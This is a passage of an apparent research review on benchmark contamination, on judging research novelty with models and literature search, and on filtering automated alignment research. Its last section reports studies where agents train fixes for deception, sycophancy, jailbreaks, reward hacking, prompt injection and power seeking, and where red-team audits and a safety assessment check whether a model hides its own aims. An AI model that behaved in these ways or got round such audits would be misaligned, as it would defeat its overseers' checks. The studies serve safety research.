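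The main problem with the version that used generated texts was too little data. With 2,000 documents per set, a classifier that saw only the text could tell the generated passages from the real ones, and this difference hid any sign that the model had trained on the real ones. Using generators trained on nearly all the data raised the version's correct results in that test from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32, but benchmarks are rarely large enough for this.

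Most of these methods also need token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Lau and colleagues instead checked whether adding context made the model's top guess for selected tokens right or wrong. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.952 in their comparison, but it shares CoDeC's logic, and they tested it on similarly unmatched datasets.

### A clean question can be predictable

Another common check is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this check gives a wrong result, using seven open models and problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Given the first 80% of each problem from 2025 and 2026, the models reproduced the ending exactly in 8.6% of cases. The rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone, which appeared after all seven models. Those matches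 can't come from memory, but AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has left to predict. There were no exact matches when the models received only 40% or 60% of a problem.

How often a model is flagged depends heavily on the length of the missing text. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Anand also used a looser measure of overlap. With each problem cut at 60%, this measure flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Stock phrases explained only about a fifth of the flags across all models. More often, the start of the problem determined its ending, for instance because the last words repeated a quantity the problem had already defined.

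Anand corrected for this by comparing each model with models from other families. If those other models can also complete a question, it is probably just predictable. With this correction, the share of MATH-500 that counted as evidence that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had seen the questions fell from 22.6% to 11.4%. For the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the corrected share was between 0.6% and 1.6%. But if every developer trained on the same leaked question, all the models could complete it, and it would wrongly be classed as just predictable.

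### A leaked question can look new

A model may have trained on a text too briefly to remember its wording. On the pretraining texts in OLMo-Detect, most of which appeared only about once in the training data, the best method had an AUROC of only 0.61. Models can also learn from a version with different wording. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 questions from a reading test and measured how far the average surprisal of those questions moved away from that of unseen ones. They subtracted any shift that appeared after the same training without the questions. On a standardised scale, the differences were:

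| What the model trained on | Difference from unseen questions |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Same words in a shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

The answer-only versions left no detectable trace, although an answer can be the most useful thing to leak. The experiment used one model with 160 million parameters, and the four groups contained different numbers of examples, so the order of the effects is more informative than their exact sizes.

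Translation can also hide the fact that a model has seen a test question. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions and tested them in English. All four improved, and the Mistral model's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Min-K%++ did no better than chance on the English questions, with AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.44. The study had no comparison models trained on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format.

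Later training can also remove the signs of a leak without necessarily removing its benefits. Anand cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Another company trained that model further on a stronger model's answers, and the resulting model did so for only 2.6%. Nobody has shown that the second model still benefits from whatever the first one memorised, but its low completion rate is poor evidence that it doesn't.

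### How many questions an audit needs

An audit that finds nothing may mean that a benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak. Shihab and colleagues worked out how to tell these apart in a study from August 2026. Suppose that a model has seen a share α of a benchmark and that the tester scores *m* questions. Let *e* be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen questions. To catch a leak 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the tester needs roughly

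$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\,e}\right)^2.$$

The share is squared, so finding a leak half as large takes four times as many questions. The best AUROC on OLMo-Detect, 0.68, corresponds to an *e* of about 0.66 if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. With that value, the formula gives:

| Share of the benchmark seen | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 |
| 50% | 57 |
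| 20% | 355 |
| 10% | 1,419 |
| 5% | 5,675 |
| 1% | about 142,000 |

A weak score can therefore detect a benchmark that leaked in full. But with the 30 problems in one year's AIME, the tester could reliably detect a leak only if the model had seen at least about 69% of them. With MATH-500, the threshold would be about 17%. A report of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless it gives the smallest share the audit could have detected.

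An audit can need even more questions than the formula gives, because the formula relies on a statistical approximation that works poorly for small samples. In all nine experiments where Shihab and colleagues checked it directly, the formula's number was too low, and the typical audit needed about 1.7 times as many questions. The formula also requires comparable questions that the model has certainly seen and others that it certainly hasn't, and an outsider auditing a closed model rarely has either.

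Shihab and colleagues define a quantity ρ that measures all the differences between a model's behaviour on seen and unseen questions. Better scoring helps only up to a limit, because no score can have an *e* greater than ρ. When $\alpha\rho\sqrt{m}$ is close to zero, no test can catch leaks much more often than it raises false alarms. If a model behaves identically on both kinds of question, ρ is zero and adding more questions won't help.

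Proving how much has leaked is even harder. Shihab and colleagues designed a certificate that puts a minimum on the share of questions that leaked, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distributions. It would need 3,500 to 79,000 questions in each comparison group to certify a leak of 10% to 20%, and it never certified any leak in their experiments.

### Detecting leaks and then filtering them out

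An apparently simple solution is to remove the flagged questions and score the model on the rest. Chai and colleagues derived what happens when the detector makes mistakes. Let FPR be the share of clean questions it wrongly removes and FNR the share of leaked questions it misses. If the model's accuracy is $A_c$ on clean questions and $A_l$ on leaked ones, its expected score after filtering is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\text{FPR})A_c+\alpha\,\text{FNR}\,A_l}{(1-\alpha)(1-\text{FPR})+\alpha\,\text{FNR}}.$$

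If 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model correctly answers 50% of the clean questions and 90% of the leaked ones, it scores 62% before any filtering. In Chai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, Min-K% missed about 14% of leaked questions when it wrongly removed 10% of clean ones. At those rates, Min-K% would keep 630 clean questions and 42 leaked ones. The leaked share would drop from 30% to 6%, and the model's score would drop to 52.5%, close to the 50% it scores on clean questions.

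Most detectors are much worse than that. With an AUROC of 0.68 and the same assumptions about normal distributions as before, a filter that removes 10% of clean questions misses about 73% of leaked ones. It would keep 219 of the 300, so 26% of the remaining questions would still be leaked and the score would be 60.3%. This table shows the scores for other amounts of leakage:

| Share leaked | No filter | Filter that misses 14% | Filter that misses 73% |
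|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| 30% | 62.0% | 52.5% | 60.3% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 65.3% | 80.6% |

The formula assumes that the clean questions a filter removes are typical of clean questions in general, but they are the predictable ones, which are probably easier on average. If the model would have answered 80% of the 70 wrongly removed questions correctly, filtering lowers its score on clean questions from 50% (350 of 700) to 46.7% (294 of 630), even though its ability hasn't changed.

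Adding back the 42 leaked questions that the better filter missed brings the score to 49.4%. This is close to the true 50% only because the remaining leaks raise the score about as much as the loss of easy questions lowers it. For a model that had seen fewer of the questions, the same filter could make the score too low.

Filtering questions separately for each model also makes the models harder to compare, because each is left with a different test. Liu and colleagues developed a method for selecting a single set of questions while limiting the expected share that any of the models has seen. In one experiment with a 10% limit, their method kept 44.7% of the clean items, while a simpler method with the same limit kept only 9.4%. When the scores reflect surprisal, the selected items are the ones the models predict least well. A misprint could therefore help a question stay in the test by making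 its text less predictable, much as random noise attracts an agent rewarded for seeking surprise.

### Newer questions and open training data

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by using questions that appeared after a model's release. Then they don't need to decide which questions the model has seen, and they can keep the easy ones. The same precaution applies to benchmarks that test whether models can judge novelty.

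A recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is new, however. Anand notes that the evaluation project MathArena found that problems similar to several from AIME 2025 were online before the contest. New tests also tend to be small. With 30 problems and a true success rate of 50%, a model's score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a set of 500 problems. The next models then train on the questions, so evaluators have to keep writing new ones and can't easily compare scores from different years.

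A model that does worse on new questions than on old ones may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Testing a model that predates both sets can help separate these explanations. If the older model shows the same drop, the new questions are probably harder.

Where developers publish their training data, evaluators can search it for test questions. Anand searched OLMo 2's training data for MATH-500 problems and found 15-word passages from 183 of the 346 that were long enough to check. A completion test on a newer model, Olmo 3, did not reveal this overlap. It flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose passages appeared in a large collection of web text, and 16 of the 163 whose passages appeared in neither of the collections Anand searched. Olmo 3's developers had removed some benchmark material, so the search doesn't show exactly what that model was trained on. The search would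 also miss paraphrases and translations, but it can't flag an easy question as leaked just because a model can predict it.

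## Does asking a model or searching the literature work better?

Most researchers who want to know whether an idea is new search for earlier work or ask a model whether anyone has studied the question, rather than measuring the idea's predictability. Another option is to measure how crowded the literature is around the idea. Predictability scores performed near chance against scientists' novelty ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, so a method would need to do only slightly better than chance to beat them on that test. But nobody appears to have tested perplexity and all three alternatives on the same ideas, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies.

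### Asking directly

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tests six models on 40 research questions from highly rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers came out after the models were trained. Zyskind put each question to the models in two ways, with the same search results both times. In the ordinary request, the user said they were about to start a project and asked whether the question had already been studied. In the forced request, the model had to answer YES or NO. Zyskind kept the paper that answers each question out of the search, so the right answer was always no.

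| Model | Judged unstudied when forced to choose | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

Most of the unclear answers described the question as open but presented earlier work as having answered most of it. The models' answers were much clearer about questions that someone had studied. When the answering paper was available, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers clearly stated that someone had studied the question.

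A model that always answered NO would score 100% in the first column, so these 40 questions can't show that the forced judgments are accurate. A mixed set of studied and unstudied questions is a better test, and on it the forced judgments were 89% to 99% accurate when both kinds of question were weighted equally.

The 8% depends on which answers two other AI models counted as plain. Zyskind also had AI models read the answers and advise whether to pursue the project. They almost never recommended dropping it, even after a hedged answer, but they more often advised explaining what was new.

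The wording of the request matters too. Of the phrasings Zyskind tried, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gap between forced and ordinary answers. The word "novel" may lead models to judge how much the work would add rather than whether anyone has done it. In another test, Zyskind compared 40 studied questions with altered, unstudied versions, withholding the papers that answered the originals. The models' estimates of the probability that a question had been studied separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84, while their novelty grades reached only 0.52.

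### The closest earlier paper

Much of the hedging comes from just one of the papers shown to the models. Zyskind gave the models unstudied questions with four related papers, one of which had answered the original version of the question. Replacing that paper with one that only shared the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%. For GPT-6 Astra, the share fell from 70% to 18%, although with either paper it judged just 5% of the questions to be already studied when forced to choose. The replacement had much less effect when a model remembered the removed paper.

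The models also exaggerated what the papers they cited had done. On the COLM questions, they made 43 claims that a paper answered the question or differed from it in only one important part. In a separate check, 34 of these claims turned out to be wrong. When the models were given the comparison between paper and question as a separate task, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

Zyskind's correction uses these more careful checks. Each answer follows a fixed template that begins with the model's forced judgment, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and then lists the other papers as related work. The template raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling models to state their judgment first helped much less, because their later descriptions of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. The template makes answers clearer but no more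 accurate, since it repeats any error in the forced judgment.

### When memory turns the verdict upside down

A model trained on a paper can mistake the paper's own idea for earlier work. Zyskind found this with a benchmark called RINoBench. Schopf and Färber (2026) built it for *Is this Idea Novel?* from 1,381 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on reviewers' scores.

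Zyskind asked six current models about 150 of these ideas, telling them to answer as of the original submission deadline. The models classified 58% of the grade-5 ideas as already studied, but only 28% of the grade-1 ideas. A filter based on these answers would have rejected grade-5 ideas about twice as often as grade-1 ideas. In a separate test, the models had to name a work that answered the question, without searching. By this measure, they recognised 72% of the grade-5 ideas and 33% of the grade-1 ideas. The likely reason is that the most original papers attracted the most discussion, which then entered the training data.

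Memory seems to have distorted the models' novelty grades less. The grades separated ideas that reviewers graded 4 or 5 from those graded 1 or 2 with an AUROC of 0.68, which was about the same for recognised and unrecognised ideas. The recognition test is imperfect, though, because it can flag the wrong work, and a model might have learned a field's later opinion of an idea without being able to name the paper.

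### Agreement with reviewers

An AUROC of 0.68 shows some ability to rank ideas, but models do badly at matching reviewers' exact grades. Schopf and Färber tested seven models, giving them about 25 related abstracts per idea on average. Their main measure, macro-F1, weights all five grades equally and runs from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored highest at 17.2, but picking grades at random would score about 18.5 on the same ideas. GPT-5's grades differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 on average, while answering 3 every time would give an average difference of 0.86.

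The models mostly gave grades of 3 and 4, and none correctly identified any grade-1 idea. This explains how a model can rank ideas better than chance and still assign the wrong grades. Zyskind averaged the ratings of several models and used reviewers' grades on other ideas to set the cut-offs between grades, which raised macro-F1 to 24.3.

Schopf and Färber also found that the models' written reasons closely resembled the reviewers'. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, found much less overlap in a test on 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language technology conference. Each model read the novelty claims in a paper's introduction and wrote an assessment. A reviewer's point counted as covered if its embedding was similar enough to that of any sentence in the assessment. The best model, which its developers had trained on peer reviews, covered 27% of the points, and GPT-5 covered at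 most 18%. The models were at a disadvantage because the reviewers had the whole paper, but giving the models related literature lowered coverage for most of them.

Reviewers' scores are a doubtful standard. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested RAG-Novelty, a system in which a model reads a paper alongside a summary of similar papers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with ICLR reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When they replaced the summary with the one for a different paper, chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. The system had apparently been detecting good papers, which reviewers also tend to call novel.

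A model's judgment of novelty can also depend on small details of the prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a paper that reviewers had praised as original and one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from a minimal prompt. Removing a sentence about reviewers' opinions from the prompt changed GPT-5.4's choice in 55.8% of pairs and cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points. They measured accuracy by assuming that the human idea was always the more novel one. Even if that assumption is sometimes wrong, one of the model's two answers must be wrong whenever it reverses its choice.

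Models may also favour questions that models wrote. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that AI judges preferred AI-generated research questions to those behind published papers, while experts preferred the questions from published papers. The AI judges' preference may come partly from the scoring, which compared the best of five generated questions with a single human one.

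### Measuring how crowded the area is

Relative Neighbor Density (RND) doesn't ask a model for an opinion at all. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, computed embeddings for about 25 million biomedical abstracts and 2.6 million from arXiv. To score an idea, RND then takes four steps:

1. Compute the idea's embedding and find the 100 closest papers.
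2. Average the idea's distance from its 50 closest papers.
3. Do the same for each of the 100 papers, using that paper's own 50 closest neighbours.
4. Report the percentage of the 100 papers whose average distance is no larger than the idea's.

In symbols, with *Q* = 50 and *P* = 100,

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{Q}d(x,x_k),\qquad \text{score}(x)=\frac{100}{P}\,\bigl|\{j: D(x_j)\le D(x)\}\bigr|,$$

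where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. If an idea's average distance is 0.30 and 82 of the 100 papers have an average of 0.30 or less, the idea scores 82. It lies in a sparser spot than most of its neighbours.

The comparison with neighbours matters because some fields are more crowded than others. Wang and colleagues tested whether scores could separate new medical papers from older computer science papers. RND had an AUROC of 0.795. A measure that used the average distance to the nearest papers without adjusting for crowding had an AUROC of 0.395, so it more often ranked the older computer science papers as more novel. A language model that received ten related papers for each idea reached at most 0.597.

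However, the test was easy. The "novel" papers were recent, and the "non-novel" ones were among the most cited of earlier years, including *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models. Influential papers attract imitators, so many similar papers surround them. RND may therefore have detected how many people had followed a paper, which reveals little about whether an unpublished idea is new. The test also included no unoriginal recent papers, which a real filter would have to reject.

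Liu and Zhai checked RND more directly by adding text to the literature that should make a paper look less novel. Adding a copy or paraphrase of the whole paper lowered its score almost every time. Scattering a quarter of its claims across other papers lowered the score in only 53% of cases. Like perplexity, RND would probably give random letters a high score, because they would lie far from any cluster of abstracts.

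### Comparing an idea facet by facet

A literature search can find the paper that an idea repeats. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this, called the Idea Novelty Checker. A language model turns the idea into search terms and possible titles, and the system also searches for passages similar to the whole idea. It keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are most similar to the idea's. A model then picks the ten that best match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism (how it works) and evaluation (how one would test it).

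Finally, a model compares the idea with those ten papers, using 15 examples labelled by experts. The idea counts as novel if any one of its facets (purpose, mechanism or evaluation) appears in none of the papers. It also counts if it combines these facets in a new way or has a new application. By this rule, a standard health survey is novel in any country where nobody has run it. Unlike with a single score, a reader can see which facet the verdict depends on and check it against the papers.

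On 32 test ideas, the checker agreed with the experts 81% of the time. The best rival prompt agreed with them 78% of the time, a difference of one idea. The same experts supplied both the examples and the test labels, which may have helped the checker.

The choice of papers seems to matter a great deal. Shahid and colleagues tested the system on 58 ideas that were not novel, and it rejected 52 of them. When they told the model to pick papers by general relevance instead of by facet, it rejected only eight of the ideas, even though the two lists of ten papers had about eight in common on average. The papers that differed may often have been decisive, or the final verdict may have been sensitive to small changes in the list. Since none of the 58 ideas was novel, the test can't measure how often the system would wrongly reject a novel one.

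Sternlicht and colleagues later found that their cheapest ordinary prompt outscored the checker and cost much less. Giving models five related abstracts helped only some of them. One model had labeled a combination of two concepts novel, in agreement with the reviewers. When it was given separate papers on each concept, it classified the idea as just a combination of existing concepts.

### Copied proposals that passed the check

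Finding the right paper is especially hard when an old idea has new wording. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Most came from the system that Si, Yang and Hashimoto used in their 2024 comparison of human and AI ideas. The experts judged that 18 documents (36%) copied a published method or borrowed heavily from a few papers. The source papers' authors confirmed this for 12 of the 18 (24% of all 50).

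One proposal followed, step by step, a published method for measuring a language model's uncertainty, but called the method's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The proposal was one of the four examples Si and colleagues had published, and their reviewers had not spotted the source. Its invented terms might well have raised its perplexity score, making it look more novel.

Telling experts to assume copying may have made them too suspicious, and in four cases a source paper's author substantially lowered the expert's rating. The experts judged only AI-generated documents, so the study doesn't show whether human proposals would have done better.

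The system's built-in check did not catch the direct copies. It searches for similar papers, has a model compare the proposal with the ten closest, and removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. They then tested how often two models could detect the copying:

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
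|---|---|---|
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |

Searching therefore worked much better than asking a model to answer from memory, and most of its remaining failures happened because the search didn't find the source. Turnitin's plagiarism detector caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi submitted. The models in these comparisons date from 2024, and newer ones can recall more of the literature. In one of Zyskind's tests, which used 40 questions that had already been studied, GPT-6 Astra could name from memory the paper that answered the question in 26 cases.

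### When a search finds nothing

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A model finds the wording improbable | Whether the idea is old |
| Reproduction test | A model can reach the idea from a given prompt | Whether anyone published it first |
| Direct question | An earlier paper exists, if the model names one and a reader confirms it | Whether there are papers the model neither knows nor finds |
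| Literature search | A particular earlier paper contains the idea, once someone has compared the two | Whether the search missed a paper |
| Density of similar papers | Few texts in one database resemble the idea | Whether one of those few contains it, and whether it makes sense |

Only a direct question or a search can produce an earlier paper for a sceptic to read, and one such paper is enough to show that an idea is old. A failed search, however, can wrongly suggest that an idea is new. GPT-6 Astra could not name the answering paper for 14 questions that had already been studied. When Zyskind also left those papers out of the supplied literature, the model judged 11 of the 14 questions unstudied.

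When a search finds no match, the strength of that evidence for novelty depends on how often the search would have found an existing paper. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals repeat published work and that a search exposes half of them, about the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table of disguised copies. Even if the search never flags a new idea by mistake, 15 of the 85 proposals that pass (18%) still repeat published work. Repeating the search with the same terms would mostly miss the same papers, so a second search should use different terms, preferably from another field.

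## Which alignment research would a predictability filter keep, and which would it discard?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. In automated alignment research, AI agents do part of this work, such as proposing ideas, running experiments or judging results. They can produce far more proposals than people can read, so an easily computed score that identifies the novel ones would be appealing.

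In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem resembles supervising AI systems smarter than people. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, measured from the weak teacher to a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

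People still chose the problem and the measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) regard this as an early stage of automation. They expect that agents will later propose the research directions as well, while people act more like a funding body that decides where resources go.

Researchers could use a predictability filter to choose which proposals get computing time, remove duplicates during a search, or decide which finished outputs people read. Mistakes in choosing proposals are the hardest to notice because nobody learns what a rejected experiment would have found, whereas a finished output that was skipped can still be read later.

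No published study appears to have filtered alignment research by likelihood or by a reproduction test, so the arguments for and against such a filter rest on indirect evidence. The closest thing to a trial is a small experiment in an August 2026 study.

### Ten alignment failures and mostly standard fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. They trained the model for about 30 minutes per method on one processor.

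The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, it used the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed,

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},$$

and then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% would score 40%, well below the ordinary average of 57%, so agents had to improve every benchmark.

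The best methods closed anywhere from 26% of the distance, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

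An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also examined how surprising the methods were. Three Claude models searched the literature and rated each idea from 1 to 100 by how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it given earlier work. Scores from 21 to 40 meant an obvious combination of standard techniques. The seven winning methods averaged 36, a random sample of the agents' ideas 33, and the human ideas 42. The winners were rated slightly less surprising than the human ideas they beat, though seven methods are too few to conclude much from the difference.

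The agents also tended to choose the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

The deception results show how a filter could discard the best agent method. Its core mechanism, which the best human idea and earlier papers also used, was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. This method closed 82% of the distance, although the study did not test how much the added pairs contributed. A reproduction test that accepted the core mechanism as a match would have rejected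 the method.

### A trial of filtering by surprise

For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a filter. Agents could train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the proposal above 60 for surprise, but they could resubmit rejected proposals without limit. The researchers also audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model converses with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

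| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's surprise rating, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Winner's surprise rating, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Distance closed on benchmarks, no filter | 23% | 41% |
| Distance closed on benchmarks, with filter | 34% | 41% |
| Effect of filter on audit result | Worse | Much better |

The same filter would have rejected both original winners, yet the agents found replacements that did at least as well on the benchmarks. This is evidence that useful methods exist outside the standard ones, but only weak evidence that the filter helped, because each filtered result comes from a single search. In a separate set of sycophancy experiments, different setups scored between 17% and 29%, and Chen and colleagues report that repeating one setup produced larger differences than that. The 11-point gain could therefore be chance. In the audit, the new sycophancy method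 was barely better than no training.

The filter also used a model's opinion of how obvious an idea was, which may differ from what likelihood or a reproduction test would show. The agents tested every proposal that passed and discarded strange but useless ideas after half an hour of computing each, but much alignment research has no such test.

### Three ways of checking research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is work that tries to improve a number, as the agents did. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people can correct mistakes using experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. People can judge what Carlsmith calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiments nor formal methods are available at the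 time.

| How people check it | What novelty adds | What a predictability filter would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | New methods, and failures nobody had thought to test for | Replications, null results, routine robustness checks, known fixes applied to new models |
| Formal proof | New proof techniques and new properties to prove | Routine proofs about particular systems |
| Thought and argument | New threats and new approaches to safety | Critiques, clarifications, and arguments that assemble known evidence |

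**Experiments.** The two studies of automated researchers include good examples of predictable work worth doing. In a robustness check, Chen and colleagues tested a method that agents had developed using only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but only 2% and −12% on two others for the same problem. Testing a method on a second benchmark is about as predictable as an experiment can be, but without it, a method that did not generalize would have looked like a success.

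Wen and colleagues report a null result from trying one of their agents' best methods in Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough. Even so, anyone planning to use it now knows that success on small models was not enough to ensure a gain there.

Applying known fixes to new models was also useful. Chen and colleagues found that the winning methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the safety gap in an audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

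In all these cases the question was predictable but the answer wasn't known, and a filter applied to proposals can measure only how predictable the question is. Filtering results introduces a different bias, because it favours surprising answers. Suppose agents test a useless safety method in 20 separate experiments, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one experiment will appear to show that the method works. If the filter passes on only that result, readers will see one success and none of the 19 failures.

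Discarding null results would be particularly harmful if people used the remaining research to decide whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe the goal of automated alignment research as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. That estimate has to include the tests that found nothing. A reproduction test might keep a proposed null hypothesis because models rarely propose them, but a likelihood score could later discard the finding because it is plainly worded.

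Novelty does help somewhat in experimental work. Wen and colleagues describe most of their agents' ideas as simple but call a few "alien". One of these was to choose training examples by how well their labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text. This method recovered 75% of the performance gap, a good result, although another method recovered 93%.

Variety among research ideas may matter more than their unpredictability. In the April study, agents that started from different research directions made faster progress than agents left to choose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. The August study found no such benefit when five agents each started from a different human idea. Neither result supports selecting for unpredictability, because familiar ideas can also be very different from one another.

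**Formal proof.** A computer can check a proof whether or not it is novel, so a novelty score adds no confidence that the proof is correct. The score could help a mathematician find new techniques among thousands of proofs, but many useful proofs would be routine. In the August study, for example, file permissions prevented the agents from reading the hidden test data. A current model might easily write a proof that those permissions had no gaps, and a reproduction test would then discard it, even though whoever runs the experiment needs that proof for that system. Deciding whether the theorem describes the right kind of safety is a separate, conceptual problem.

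Conceptual work relies on thought and argument. Carlsmith's examples include early proposals to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other, and analyses of how a trained model might acquire goals of its own. Novelty may be most valuable in this kind of work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and someone has to think of a failure before anyone can build a benchmark for it.

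But a filter is also least able to distinguish insight from nonsense here, because no experiment will remove the nonsense afterwards. It could also discard a good safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, because most of the evidence may be familiar. The value of a safety case depends on whether that evidence supports the conclusion. Carlsmith notes that people have a poor record of settling such questions, and Bowkis and colleagues list choosing research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

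### How well can experts and models judge proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

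The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The 19 AI models tested agreed with them between 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Even Claude Fable 5's 60% may be partly luck. With 92 independent pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests some real ability.

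The experts' 77% applies only to clear cases. Before the discussions and the selection of pairs, they agreed 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements and found that 23% came from different expectations about an experiment's results and 21% from weighting importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work.

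A novelty score is hard to validate when neither experts nor models can judge proposals reliably, because the test depends on those same judgements. These are also the cases where a definite number that takes little effort to produce looks appealing. Suppose a score picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that it beats guessing, its designers would need about 200 pairs if they knew for certain which proposal in each pair was better. If experts make independent errors and agree on 77% of pairs, each is right about 87% of the time, and the designers would need about 360 pairs. If the experts agree on only 53%, each is right about 62% of the time, and the designers would need about 3,300 pairs.

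### Did the experts prefer novel proposals?

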